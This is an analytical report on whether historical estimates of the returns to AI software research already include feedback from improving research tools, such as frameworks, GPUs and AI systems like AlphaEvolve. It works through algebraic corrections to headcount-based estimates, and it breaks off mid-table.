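# Do past estimates of the returns to AI research already include feedback from better research tools?

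## What are the returns to AI research, and why does it matter what they include?

AI systems improve for two main reasons. Developers train them with more computing power, and researchers find ways to get more out of a given amount of it, through better model designs, training methods and data. People in the field call the second source software progress or algorithmic progress. The returns to AI research measure how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Economists have estimated the same measure for research on farm crops, medicines and computer chips.

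The returns to research matter especially in AI because AI systems may come to do the research themselves. Better software would then mean more research labour, which would produce still better software, and the returns would determine whether progress speeds up or dies away. But the existing estimates come from years in which people did the research, using steadily better compilers, software libraries and chips, and lately AI coding assistants. The estimates may therefore already include some of the feedback that forecasters use them to predict.

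### Software efficiency as a residual

Software efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If this year's methods reach last year's score with a third of the operations, A has tripled. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, illustrates this with a graph of performance against training compute. A better method moves the whole curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the gain in efficiency.

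Nobody observes A directly. Analysts collect models with known training compute, performance scores and release dates, estimate how much of the improvement over time extra compute alone would have produced, and attribute the rest to software. In the simplest version, capability equals A times training compute, so A is capability divided by compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this estimate to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot explain by more labour or capital and therefore attribute to productivity.

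*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of this kind. They fitted a model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI's newer best guess, which also covers post-training, is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

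Thin data explain part of that spread. The rest arises because a residual includes everything that the analyst's account of compute leaves out. That covers better training data as well as better algorithms, and may include some of the effect of compute itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an older type of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind current language models. At a performance level that a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 operations, all the innovations tested produced a combined gain of only about 7.9 times. At the much larger compute budgets of 2023, the move from LSTM to Transformer alone made up 72% of the measured gain (in logarithms). This suggests that much of the measured progress came from a few older ideas becoming more effective as budgets grew, and less of it from a steady stream of new ideas. Epoch AI points out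 that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations while the conclusion extends to 10^23, so the result deserves some caution.

The residual also measures only how much compute was saved, not how researchers found the saving or what tools they used. A trick that one person found in an afternoon with a good software library raises A exactly as much as it would have if it had taken a team a year to find.

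### The law of motion

On the other side of the relation stands research input, R: everything that goes into producing new AI methods at a given time, including people, the compute they use for experiments, and any AI labour. The economist Charles Jones proposed a formula in 1995 to link research to productivity in the whole economy, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it reads:

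dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which software efficiency improves. The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding among researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the improvement made in a given month. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted because people duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.5, a lab would need four times the input to double its speed of improvement.

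The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. This is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns speed into a percentage growth rate:

growth of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

When β is above zero, each rise in A lowers the growth rate that a fixed amount of research can sustain, because the easy ideas have already been found.

Now suppose that A grows at a constant percentage rate, as it roughly has. The right-hand side must then be constant too, so R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. That means λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, and rearranging gives the returns to research:

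r = λ/β = (growth of A) / (growth of R)

An analyst can estimate r from two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately. If efficiency doubles twice in the time that research input doubles once, r is 2. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, counting all the work ever done in the field. The two definitions agree under steady exponential growth, because cumulative research then grows at the same rate as current research input.

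Erdil and colleagues call dividing one growth rate by the other the "naive method", which they consider good for rough estimates but liable to mislead when λ is small. They also note that the analyst may not know what R is, a problem that no statistical method removes. If R stands for the number of researchers, it can miss ideas from neighbouring fields, growth in the compute available for experiments, and improvements in machines and scientific equipment. This report uses "headcount estimate" for an estimate of r that measures research input only by the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson base their case largely on headcount estimates.

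### Why the dividing line is at one

Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model in which a fixed stock of computer hardware runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same hardware can then run two such researchers. The pace after that depends on how much more work the next doubling needs.

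If each doubling needs three times the work of the last, the second takes six papers, which two AI researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the research workforce keeps growing, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. If each doubling needs only one and a half times the work of the last, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, and the third takes little more than a month. The times keep shrinking and add up to eight months, by which point the toy model has produced infinitely many doublings. Physical limits would take effect well before then.

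| Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Papers for the first three doublings | Months they take | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2 times | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 times | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 |

In the middle row the work doubles each time and so does the workforce, and the two cancel. That is r = 1. (The values of r follow from the first column. When each doubling takes three times the work of the last, cumulative work in the long run also triples per doubling of efficiency. Tripling is 1.58 doublings, and 1 divided by 1.58 is 0.63.)

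The law of motion gives the same result in general. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets it out for full automation, in which AI systems can do every task in AI research without human labour. With a fixed stock of compute c, research input is c times A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same machines do twice the research. Replacing R with cA makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, which is the same condition as r being larger than 1, and slows down if λ is smaller than β.

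That substitution simplifies in two ways. First, the number of AI researchers that fit on a given set of chips depends on how efficiently the software runs, but most data on A concern how efficiently it trains. Eth and Davidson assume that the two improve at about the same pace. Second, the substitution treats research as pure thinking. Epoch AI warns that if progress depends on experiments, and better software does little to reduce the compute they use, the simple model overstates the likelihood of runaway progress.

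Software can still improve quickly when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that software is doubling every month when full automation arrives. At r = 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which is still roughly a thirtyfold improvement in a bit under a year. At r = 3, the same doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### From human research to AI research

Applying any of this to the future depends on assuming that the relation between research work and progress will stay the same when AI systems replace human researchers. AI systems that do all of AI research do not exist yet, so nobody can measure the returns to their work. Eth and Davidson instead estimate r from human research and apply it to AI systems. Once AI does the research, they write, "we'll simply be in the special case" where the work comes from AI systems.

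Eth and Davidson give reasons for the shape of the relation between research effort and progress. Researchers tend to find easier ideas first, and each idea tends to improve software by some percentage. In many industries, including solar panels and transistors, costs have fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. They grant that most of this evidence is speculative or indirect and that a mistake here could overturn their analysis. Even if the evidence is sound, it supports a regular relation for human workers with the equipment of their day, and doesn't show whether the same exponent holds when the workers are AI systems.

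Cunningham and colleagues do the same and state the assumption openly. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity of research effort, and assume that every ingredient acts on the existing stock of methods in the same way. Under this assumption, a rise in effort from AI has the same effect as an equal rise from hiring, which lets them use historical data on human research to predict the effect of AI research.

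Published estimates of r are uncertain and lie on both sides of 1, so even a modest correction could change whether software progress is forecast to speed up or slow down. To illustrate, if r were 1.2, each doubling of software would take about 11% less time than the one before, and the eleventh would take about a third as long as the first. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take about 19% longer than the one before, and the eleventh would take nearly six times as long as the first.

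### A feedback loop is not yet an acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration. A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs today become inputs to the same system tomorrow. Most technologies arguably have one, and AI has had them for a long time. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition, which requires the growth rate of AI progress to rise while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. The fact that computers have helped people build better computers for decades is evidence of a feedback loop, but doesn't by itself show that this stronger condition holds.

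Under the law of motion, a technology's past progress can help its future progress without making its growth accelerate. If R is constant and β is 0.5, a fourfold rise in A doubles the absolute speed of improvement. The percentage growth rate still falls by half, because the stock being improved has grown fourfold. With R constant, growth accelerates only if a 1% rise in A raises the speed of improvement by more than 1%, which requires β below zero. When AI does research, A can also affect its own improvement through R, because better software then raises R.

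Steady growth in the past therefore doesn't prove that feedback was absent. Feedback may have been present but too weak to cause acceleration by itself, while growing numbers of researchers and amounts of compute kept progress going. If so, the historical data analysts use to estimate r already include some of the effect of feedback.

How much of the feedback from better research tools past estimates already include depends on the kind of tool. Outside tools improve independently of AI research. They include general-purpose compilers and, for most of the period the estimates cover, faster chips. Field-built tools are tools and methods that AI researchers, rather than AI models, made for use in AI research. A standard example is automatic differentiation frameworks, which calculate how to adjust each of a network's parameters during training. AI-derived tools are AI models that do part of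 the research work, from coding assistants to agents that run experiments on their own.

Each research tool raises three questions. Do the measured returns already include its past improvement? Does a forecast that adds AI researchers on top of those returns count that improvement twice? Would the tool keep improving once people no longer take part in the research and compute has stopped growing?

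## Which tools made AI researchers more productive before AI could do research?

Testing an idea in AI means writing a program, working out the calculations that train the model, running it on some machine, and adjusting its settings until it works. New tools have cut the labour in each step since the 1950s, but how much they sped up research is mostly unknown. Many engineers have timed a program before and after a change. Measuring the effect on research output is much harder, because it requires a comparison with researchers who lacked the tool, and a good tool spreads through the field within a few years. Most of the evidence therefore consists of running times, adoption counts and plausible accounts of how tools helped.

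### Compilers and numerical libraries

The oldest of these tools did not come from AI research. A compiler translates a human-readable program into instructions for a particular machine, so programmers don't have to write those instructions themselves. IBM released the first widely used compiler, for the language Fortran, in 1957. Numerical libraries contain ready-made routines for common calculations such as multiplying matrices. BLAS, a standard set of these routines, appeared in 1979, and NumPy, a convenient equivalent for Python, followed in 2006. Physicists, engineers and statisticians needed this software anyway, so it is a clear case of an outside tool.

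Later compilers are a less clear case. Neural network frameworks, the software in which researchers define and train their models, generate much of their own code. *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) explains that this code has to be optimised automatically because programmers can't tune it by hand. AI companies therefore built compilers, such as Google's XLA. AI models have also contributed to compilers used far beyond AI. Thomas Woodside's list *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* includes a 2022 case in which neural networks helped to optimise code in the LLVM compiler system.

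Nobody appears to have measured how compilers and libraries affected AI researchers' output. These tools almost certainly helped enormously, since writing a modern network in machine instructions would be close to impossible. But most of that help came decades before 2012, the first year of data in the best-known estimate of software progress.

### GPUs and the software that made them usable

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers developed them for video games, but they also suit neural networks, because training consists largely of matrix multiplication, which divides well into small parallel pieces. At first, researchers had to express their calculations as graphics operations. Nvidia removed this requirement in 2007 with CUDA, which let programmers write general calculations for its GPUs in a language close to C. In 2014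 Nvidia added cuDNN, a library of tuned routines for neural networks.

GPUs and CUDA began as tools from outside AI, since games and scientific computing funded the early chips. cuDNN and the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google presented in 2016, are closer to tools built by the field, because they were designed for neural networks. By then, the success of neural networks had created demand for better chips and was drawing money into hardware, although people still designed the chips.

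Some researchers have access to more GPUs than others, which allows at least a rough comparison. Among the language researchers who answered the survey in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% had access to fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 of the 229 respondents accounted for about 86% of all the GPUs reported.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) compares GPU use with citations and awards for 13,921 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Papers that reported more computing capability did better on several citation measures, but capability explained little of the difference between papers. The number of GPUs had the most consistent link with citations. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) has a similar result for research on foundation models, the large general-purpose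 models that others build on. In that study, though, the number of GPUs showed no consistent trend, and access to high-throughput computing seemed to matter more. Some highly cited papers came from institutions with modest equipment.

These are correlations, and well-equipped laboratories also attract strong researchers. A more serious problem is that citations measure how attention is divided among papers. If faster chips had doubled everyone's output, comparing papers from the same years would not reveal the gain. The weak link between GPUs and citations therefore doesn't rule out a large benefit to the field as a whole, and no one seems to have measured that benefit directly.

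### Automatic differentiation

A program trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its error. For each parameter, the program needs a derivative, the change in the error per unit of a very small change in that parameter.

A toy network has two parameters, w₁ and w₂. It multiplies an input x by w₁ to get an intermediate value h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get a prediction y. The error E is the squared difference between y and the correct answer t. In this example, x is 3, w₁ is 2, w₂ is 0.5 and t is 2.

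| Quantity | Forward calculation | Value | Derivative of E with respect to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | w₁ × x | 6 | 2 × w₂ = 1 |
| y | w₂ × h | 3 | 2 × (y − t) = 2 |
| E | (y − t)² | 1 | 1 |

The program fills in the values from top to bottom and the derivatives from bottom to top. It computes each derivative using only the one below it and the rule for a single operation. The derivatives for the parameters come last, and they are 2 × h = 12 for w₂ and 1 × x = 3 for w₁. Both are positive, so lowering either parameter a little reduces the error.

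Without automatic differentiation, a researcher had to derive two formulas on paper:

derivative for w₂ = 2(y − t) · h

derivative for w₁ = 2(y − t) · w₂ · x

The researcher then programmed these formulas separately from the network itself. Suppose the researcher wants to test whether squaring h, so that y = w₂ · h², improves the predictions. Both formulas change, to 2(y − t) · h² and 2(y − t) · w₂ · 2h · x. A mistake in either may not stop the program, but the network may learn badly, and the researcher may blame the idea. With automatic differentiation, the researcher changes only the line that computes y, and the software computes the derivatives. A real network has many kinds of layer and far more parameters, so automatic differentiation saves much more work per idea.

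*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes how much effort researchers used to spend working out derivatives by hand and why other ways of avoiding that work fell short. Nudging each parameter and rerunning the network takes about one run per parameter, which is impractical with millions of them. Algebra software can derive the formulas, but they may grow exponentially longer than the original expression. Automatic differentiation takes only a small constant multiple of the original calculation's computing time, and it works on ordinary programs with loops and branches.

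The mathematics of automatic differentiation came largely from outside AI. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) traces it to a 1964 paper, a 1980 doctoral thesis and further work in the late 1980s. AI researchers had long used a special case, backpropagation, to train standard networks, but *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) describes the general technique as "underused, if not unknown" in machine learning. Baydin and colleagues add that the fields of machine learning and automatic differentiation sometimes rediscovered each other's results. The general technique had thus been available for decades but did little for AI until people in the field built convenient software around it.

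A group at the University of Montreal was the first to automate the derivation of gradients on a large scale, with Theano in the late 2000s. Baydin and colleagues class Theano as algebra software rather than automatic differentiation, but it also removed the need to derive gradients by hand. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) dates the start of TensorFlow to 2011, at the research group Google Brain, and its public release to 2015. Facebook's AI researchers followed with PyTorch around the start of 2017, and Google researchers with JAX in 2018. The frameworks depended on earlier AI progress, because the success of deep learning gave these companies a reason to pay for the work, but they count as field-built tools because people wrote them.

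Frameworks also made some ideas easier to try than others. In 2018, according to *Automatic differentiation in ML*, Theano and TensorFlow couldn't handle recursion, which some models need, and PyTorch slowed down on models made of many small calculations.

Eric Drexler argues in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that Theano and its successors made neural networks, once a specialised practice, widely accessible, and that this helped set off the deep learning revolution, along with large datasets and GPUs. This is plausible, but Drexler gives no data for it, and the three causes arrived close enough together that it would be hard to tell how much the tools alone sped up research.

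*PyTorch* (2019), a paper by the framework's developers, says that the effect of their design on ease of use is hard to measure, and instead counts how often papers mentioned the framework. *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*, published in The Gradient, found that PyTorch had a majority over TensorFlow at every major research conference by that year. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) puts PyTorch's share at about 80% of the 2023 papers that named a framework at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It also reports an experiment in which training took about 25% less time in PyTorch than in TensorFlow. These figures show which framework researchers preferred and how the two compared in speed, but not how many more ideas a researcher could test with a framework than by deriving gradients by hand.

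*A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) comes closest to a causal study. It estimates how deep learning changed the number of publications in different areas of computer science, but it treats deep learning as a single cause, so it can't isolate the contribution of frameworks. Project lengths might be more informative. In the survey in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, projects lasted about five months on average and had a median of four contributors. A comparable figure for project length from before 2010 would provide a baseline, but none seems to exist.

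### Shared data, pretrained models and training infrastructure

Shared datasets save each research group from collecting and labelling its own examples, and they make results comparable. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009, did this for image recognition. People labelled the photographs, so the dataset's quality didn't depend on how good AI models were at the time.

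Pretrained models save researchers from having to train a model from scratch. An early example is BERT, a 2018 language model from Google that other groups adapted to their own tasks. Hugging Face's Transformers library later made many such models available through PyTorch and TensorFlow. In the survey of language researchers, 62% of respondents could use fewer than eight GPUs, the number used in one academic recipe for training BERT. A downloaded model would have given most of them a starting point that they couldn't easily have produced themselves.

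Pretrained models are a product of AI progress and improve with it, which makes them close to AI-derived tools, but they belong with the field-built tools because people still do the research. The software for running large experiments has mixed origins. AI laboratories wrote much of the code that spreads training across many machines and recovers it after a failure. Docker and Kubernetes, which package programs and distribute them over a cluster, came from general cloud computing. For this whole group, the benefit to research output is plausible but remains unquantified.

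### Automated search for settings and designs

Before training starts, a researcher has to choose some settings, called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The crudest method is to try every combination, which takes 1,000 training runs for three settings with ten possible values each. Bayesian methods use the results so far to choose the next combination. Multi-fidelity methods start with many short or small runs and continue only the promising ones.

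Drexler writes, again without data, that these methods often save an order of magnitude compared with a naive grid search. Even if that is right, the saving over ordinary practice must be smaller, because an experienced researcher would never have run all 1,000 combinations.

Architecture search applies the same approach to the design of the network. In one version from 2016, a neural network proposes designs, a program trains and tests them, and the first network learns from the scores to propose better ones. This is an early AI-derived tool, since an AI model does part of a researcher's job. Its effect on the field seems to have been limited, since researchers at Google designed the dominant architecture, the Transformer, by hand in 2017.

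### AI applied to chips, matrix multiplication and kernels

Google has produced the best-documented cases of AI improving the inputs to AI. The earliest, AlphaChip, arranges the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory arrays. It places the blocks one at a time and receives a score for wire length, density and congestion. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. It also reports that in a blind internal comparison in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, excluding ties.

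Outside researchers have not confirmed this advantage. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested the public version of AlphaChip against human experts and simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that makes random changes and applies a gradually stricter test for keeping them. Both did better and used far less computation.

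Goldie and colleagues object that an earlier version of these tests skipped AlphaChip's training on previous chips, used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, stopped training too soon, and relied on outdated chip technology. Cheng and colleagues have since revised their paper to address these points. They started from Google's pretrained model, used about ten times as many processes as before, doubled the training, and added modern test cases, and they reached the same conclusion. The journal *Nature*, which published the original paper in 2021, investigated the complaints and upheld the work in 2024. But as of November 2025, the original data and code were not fully public.

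Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they were fit for production, since a faulty chip would be very expensive. But it doesn't show that annealing would have done worse on the same blocks. There also seems to be no public estimate of how the layouts affected the cost of training a model.

AlphaTensor searches for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. The school method needs 8 for two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs 7, and applying it twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) used AlphaTensor to reduce this to 47, but only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1, which is not how researchers normally train networks. In ordinary arithmetic, they reduced the count from 80 to 76 for multiplying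 a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one. They also tuned some methods for particular hardware and report that these ran faster than human-designed ones.

AI was not essential for such records. Within about two months of AlphaTensor's publication, *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) presented a method based on random walks, with no neural network. The method beat AlphaTensor's record for 5×5 matrices, according to *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026).

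Three years later AlphaEvolve, a newer Google system, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) soon removed the need for complex numbers. But fewer multiplications don't guarantee a faster program. The version in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) also needs 204 additions, subtractions and scalings. No one has published a saving from using any of these methods to train a large model.

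Researchers have also applied AlphaEvolve to a more direct target, the small programs called kernels that carry out a network's basic operations on a chip. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, a person supplies a starting program and a test that scores any version of it. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code, the system runs and scores the results, and the next round builds on the good versions. The method therefore suits only problems where a computer can do the scoring.

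AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing up the calculation in an important matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, since a 23% speedup cuts the time per call by 19%, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. At the 8-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated, software progress yields a 1% saving about every three and a half days. The comparison is loose because they counted arithmetic operations, while a faster kernel saves time.

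Novikov and colleagues report other gains:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's total computing resources on average.
- A kernel for attention, the central operation of a Transformer, ran 32% faster. This was for a model in use, so it has no bearing on training cost.
- AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, but Google's standard design software caught the same flaw independently.

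Google made all these measurements itself. The one closest to research output is the time kernel tuning took, which fell from several months of engineering to days of automated experiments. This is a large saving, but it covers one narrow task and was measured without a controlled comparison.

Google DeepMind's May update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the system as a regular tool in TPU design. It reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, which had previously taken people months, and that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its large models. It gives no new figure for Gemini's training cost.

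Other groups now build similar systems. The best variant of *MKEvolve* (2026), using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, wrote correct code for 96% of 50 kernel-writing problems. Its code ran faster than the reference on 58% of the problems and twice as fast on 4%. These benchmark results don't show how much an already tuned training run would speed up.

General progress in AI feeds back into AlphaEvolve automatically, as it does into coding assistants. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performs better when its underlying language model is better. The two earlier Google systems, AlphaChip and AlphaTensor, rely on networks trained for a single job, so a better language model does not directly improve them.

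The table sorts the tools by who or what does the improving.

| Kind | Tool | Dependence on earlier AI progress | Best available measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | General compilers and numerical libraries | None at first; some AI-based optimisation by 2022 | None for research output |
| Outside | GPUs and CUDA | None at first; later, demand from AI | Weak link between GPU access and citations |
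| Field-built | cuDNN and TPUs | Demand from AI | None for research output |
| Field-built | Theano, TensorFlow, PyTorch, JAX | Funding and demand; the mathematics is older and largely from outside | Adoption and running times only |
| Field-built | Datasets, pretrained models, training infrastructure | Direct for pretrained models; some infrastructure comes from outside | None for research output |
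| Field-built | Hyperparameter search | Little | A tenfold saving over grid search, claimed without data |
| AI-derived | Architecture search | Uses neural networks trained for the task | None for research output |
| AI-derived | AlphaChip | Uses a network trained for the task | Better layouts according to Google, disputed by Cheng and colleagues |
| AI-derived | AlphaTensor | Uses a network trained for the task | 47 multiplications instead of 49, in 0-and-1 arithmetic |
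| AI-derived | AlphaEvolve | Direct: improves with the underlying language model | 1% off Gemini's training time, measured by Google |

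## Where does a better tool show up in an estimate of returns?

If better tools helped researchers in the past, the measured growth in software efficiency already includes the benefit. An analyst who doesn't count the tools as an input attributes their contribution to the inputs that are counted, usually people, and may overestimate the returns. The size of the error depends on where the tools come from and how the analyst counts input.

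Algebra in this section without a cited source is this report's own. It starts from the result that under steady growth r = g_A / g_R, where g_A and g_R are the growth rates of software efficiency and research input. Growth rates in the examples are logarithmic, so when two quantities multiply, their growth rates add.

In the main example, which uses illustrative figures, software efficiency (A) grows at a continuously compounded rate of 70% a year and the number of researchers at 50%. This means that efficiency roughly doubles each year and the workforce grows by about 65%. A headcount estimate, which counts only people, gives returns of 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4.

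### Outside tools

Let L be the number of people and Z the quality of tools that improve independently of AI research. If doubling Z has the same effect as doubling the number of people, then

R = L · Z

Research input grows at the rate g_L + g_Z, and the true returns are

r = g_A / (g_L + g_Z)

A headcount estimate is g_A / g_L, which is too high if the tools were improving. If tool quality grew by 10% a year in the example, the true value would be 0.70 / 0.60, or about 1.17. Tool quality would have to grow by 20% a year, doubling every three and a half years, for the true value to be 1.

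Only improvements in tools during the period studied affect the estimate, including new tools that arrive partway through. Researchers had compilers in both 2012 and 2023, so the basic benefit of having a compiler cancels out, however large it is. If a new tool doubles everyone's output and spreads evenly over a ten-year period, tool quality grows by about 7% a year and the true r in the example is about 1.23. If the data cover only five years and the tool spreads within them, the true r is about 1.10.

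The same error can arise in estimates for other technologies. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity in fields such as computer chips, crops and medicine. They note that help from other fields, such as a discovery in materials science that improves chips, would show up in their data as higher research productivity. They still found productivity falling steeply. Doubling the density of chips, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Uncounted outside help would mean that the true decline was even steeper, so the error doesn't weaken their argument. It matters more in AI, where estimates of r lie on both sides of 1.

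There is little evidence on how fast outside tools improve. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimate that the productivity of research labour in the United States rose by about 1% a year from 1968 to 2019, after accounting for research capital. At that rate, r in the example would fall only from 1.4 to 1.37. But this estimate is a weak guide to AI because it averages over all kinds of research, measures output by patent applications, and includes productivity gains from sources other than better tools.

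Writing R as L times Z also treats a better tool like more people, who may duplicate each other's work. If λ, the crowding exponent, is 0.5, doubling the number of people increases the rate of improvement by only 41%. A tool that makes each person twice as fast might come closer to doubling that rate, because there are no new people to coordinate. If such a tool avoids crowding entirely, the headcount estimate is too high by twice as much as the simple formula implies.

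With faster chips, measured software progress may also include some of the effect of extra compute. That would make g_A too large as well as g_R too small, and both errors raise the estimated r. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that r would be lower than the historical data suggest if compute stopped growing or grew slowly.

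### AI-derived tools

When AI models do part of the research, the tool improves because the research succeeds. Let τ (tau) be the feedback strength, so that a 1% improvement in software speeds up research by τ per cent. Then

R = L · A^τ

and research input grows at the rate g_L + τ · g_A. Writing r_h for the headcount estimate g_A / g_L, the true returns are

r = g_A / (g_L + τ · g_A) = r_h / (1 + τ · r_h)

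| Feedback strength τ | Growth of research input | Headcount estimate | True r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 1.4 | 1.23 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 1.4 | 1.09 |
| 0.3 | 71% | 1.4 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 1.4 | 0.82 |

The true value falls below 1 once the feedback strength exceeds about 0.29. The formula is equivalent to 1/r = 1/r_h + τ, so high estimates need the largest corrections. With τ at 0.2, a headcount estimate of 3 falls to 1.9, while an estimate of 0.8 falls only to 0.69.

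A headcount estimate of 1.4 is still valid as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the number of people doubles and AI tools keep improving as they did before. It does not measure the return to all research input, which includes the work of AI models.

AI models also improve because developers train them with more compute. If the benefit to research depends on capability, meaning A times training compute T, research input grows at g_L + τ · (g_A + g_T). Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or about 150% in logarithmic terms. At a feedback strength of only 0.1, research input in the example would grow by 72% a year, and r would be 0.97 instead of the 1.23 in the table. Much of the improvement in AI-derived tools may therefore come from outside AI research.

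These corrections apply only to years when AI models did a noticeable share of the work. Before coding assistants became useful, τ was probably close to zero.

### Field-built tools

Frameworks such as PyTorch are part of the field's accumulated methods. Suppose that each 1% rise in A lowers the growth rate by ν (nu) per cent, because the easy ideas run out, and raises it by φ (phi) per cent, because the field's tools get better. Then

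growth of A = R^λ · A^(−ν) · A^φ

so the exponent β in the law of motion is ν − φ. Historical data on A and R can reveal at most the difference between the two.

Two research fields could both have λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, and therefore r = 1.4. In the first, tools make no difference and ν is 0.5. In the second, ideas run out faster, with ν at 0.9, but better tools offset 0.4 of that ν. Both fields would have had the same history. If tools stopped improving, r would stay at 1.4 in the first field but fall to 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, in the second.

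The algebra is the same as for AI-derived tools, since both multiply the growth rate by a power of A. In practice, though, a lab can get more AI labour by running more copies of a model, just as it can hire more people, so AI labour belongs in R. A lab gains nothing by installing PyTorch twice, so PyTorch's effect belongs in β.

Under this convention, a headcount estimate accounts for field-built tools correctly if they improve in step with A. They may not, because a company may fund a framework team for commercial reasons, or a technique may go unused for decades, as automatic differentiation did. Improvements that are out of step with A make the headcount estimate too high, as improvements in outside tools do.

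The estimate of r also depends on whether the headcount includes the people who build the tools. Chan and colleagues note that counting paper authors in one area can bias r in either direction. If the count leaves out framework engineers, and their number grows faster than the number of authors, measured input grows too slowly and r comes out too high. But Erdil and colleagues observe that in a young field, narrow counts often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base, which lowers the estimated r.

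Counting research activity avoids some of these problems. For the chess program Stockfish, Epoch AI counts tests of proposed changes. This count includes the effect of tools that let developers run more tests, but not of tools that help them choose better changes to test.

### Dividing spending by wages

Economists often measure research input in money. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of educated workers to get the "effective" number of researchers, which is the number the whole budget could hire. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, points out that this differs from a headcount because part of the budget pays for equipment and materials. Its advantage over a headcount is that if labs must hire less talented people at lower salaries as they expand, these people add less to the measured input.

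This measure includes the money spent on compute but misses the fall in its price. Suppose a lab spends half its budget on people and half on compute for experiments, and that people and compute contribute equally to research:

| Annual growth | People | Compute | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Price | 5% | −35% | −15% |
| Spending | 55% | 55% | 55% |

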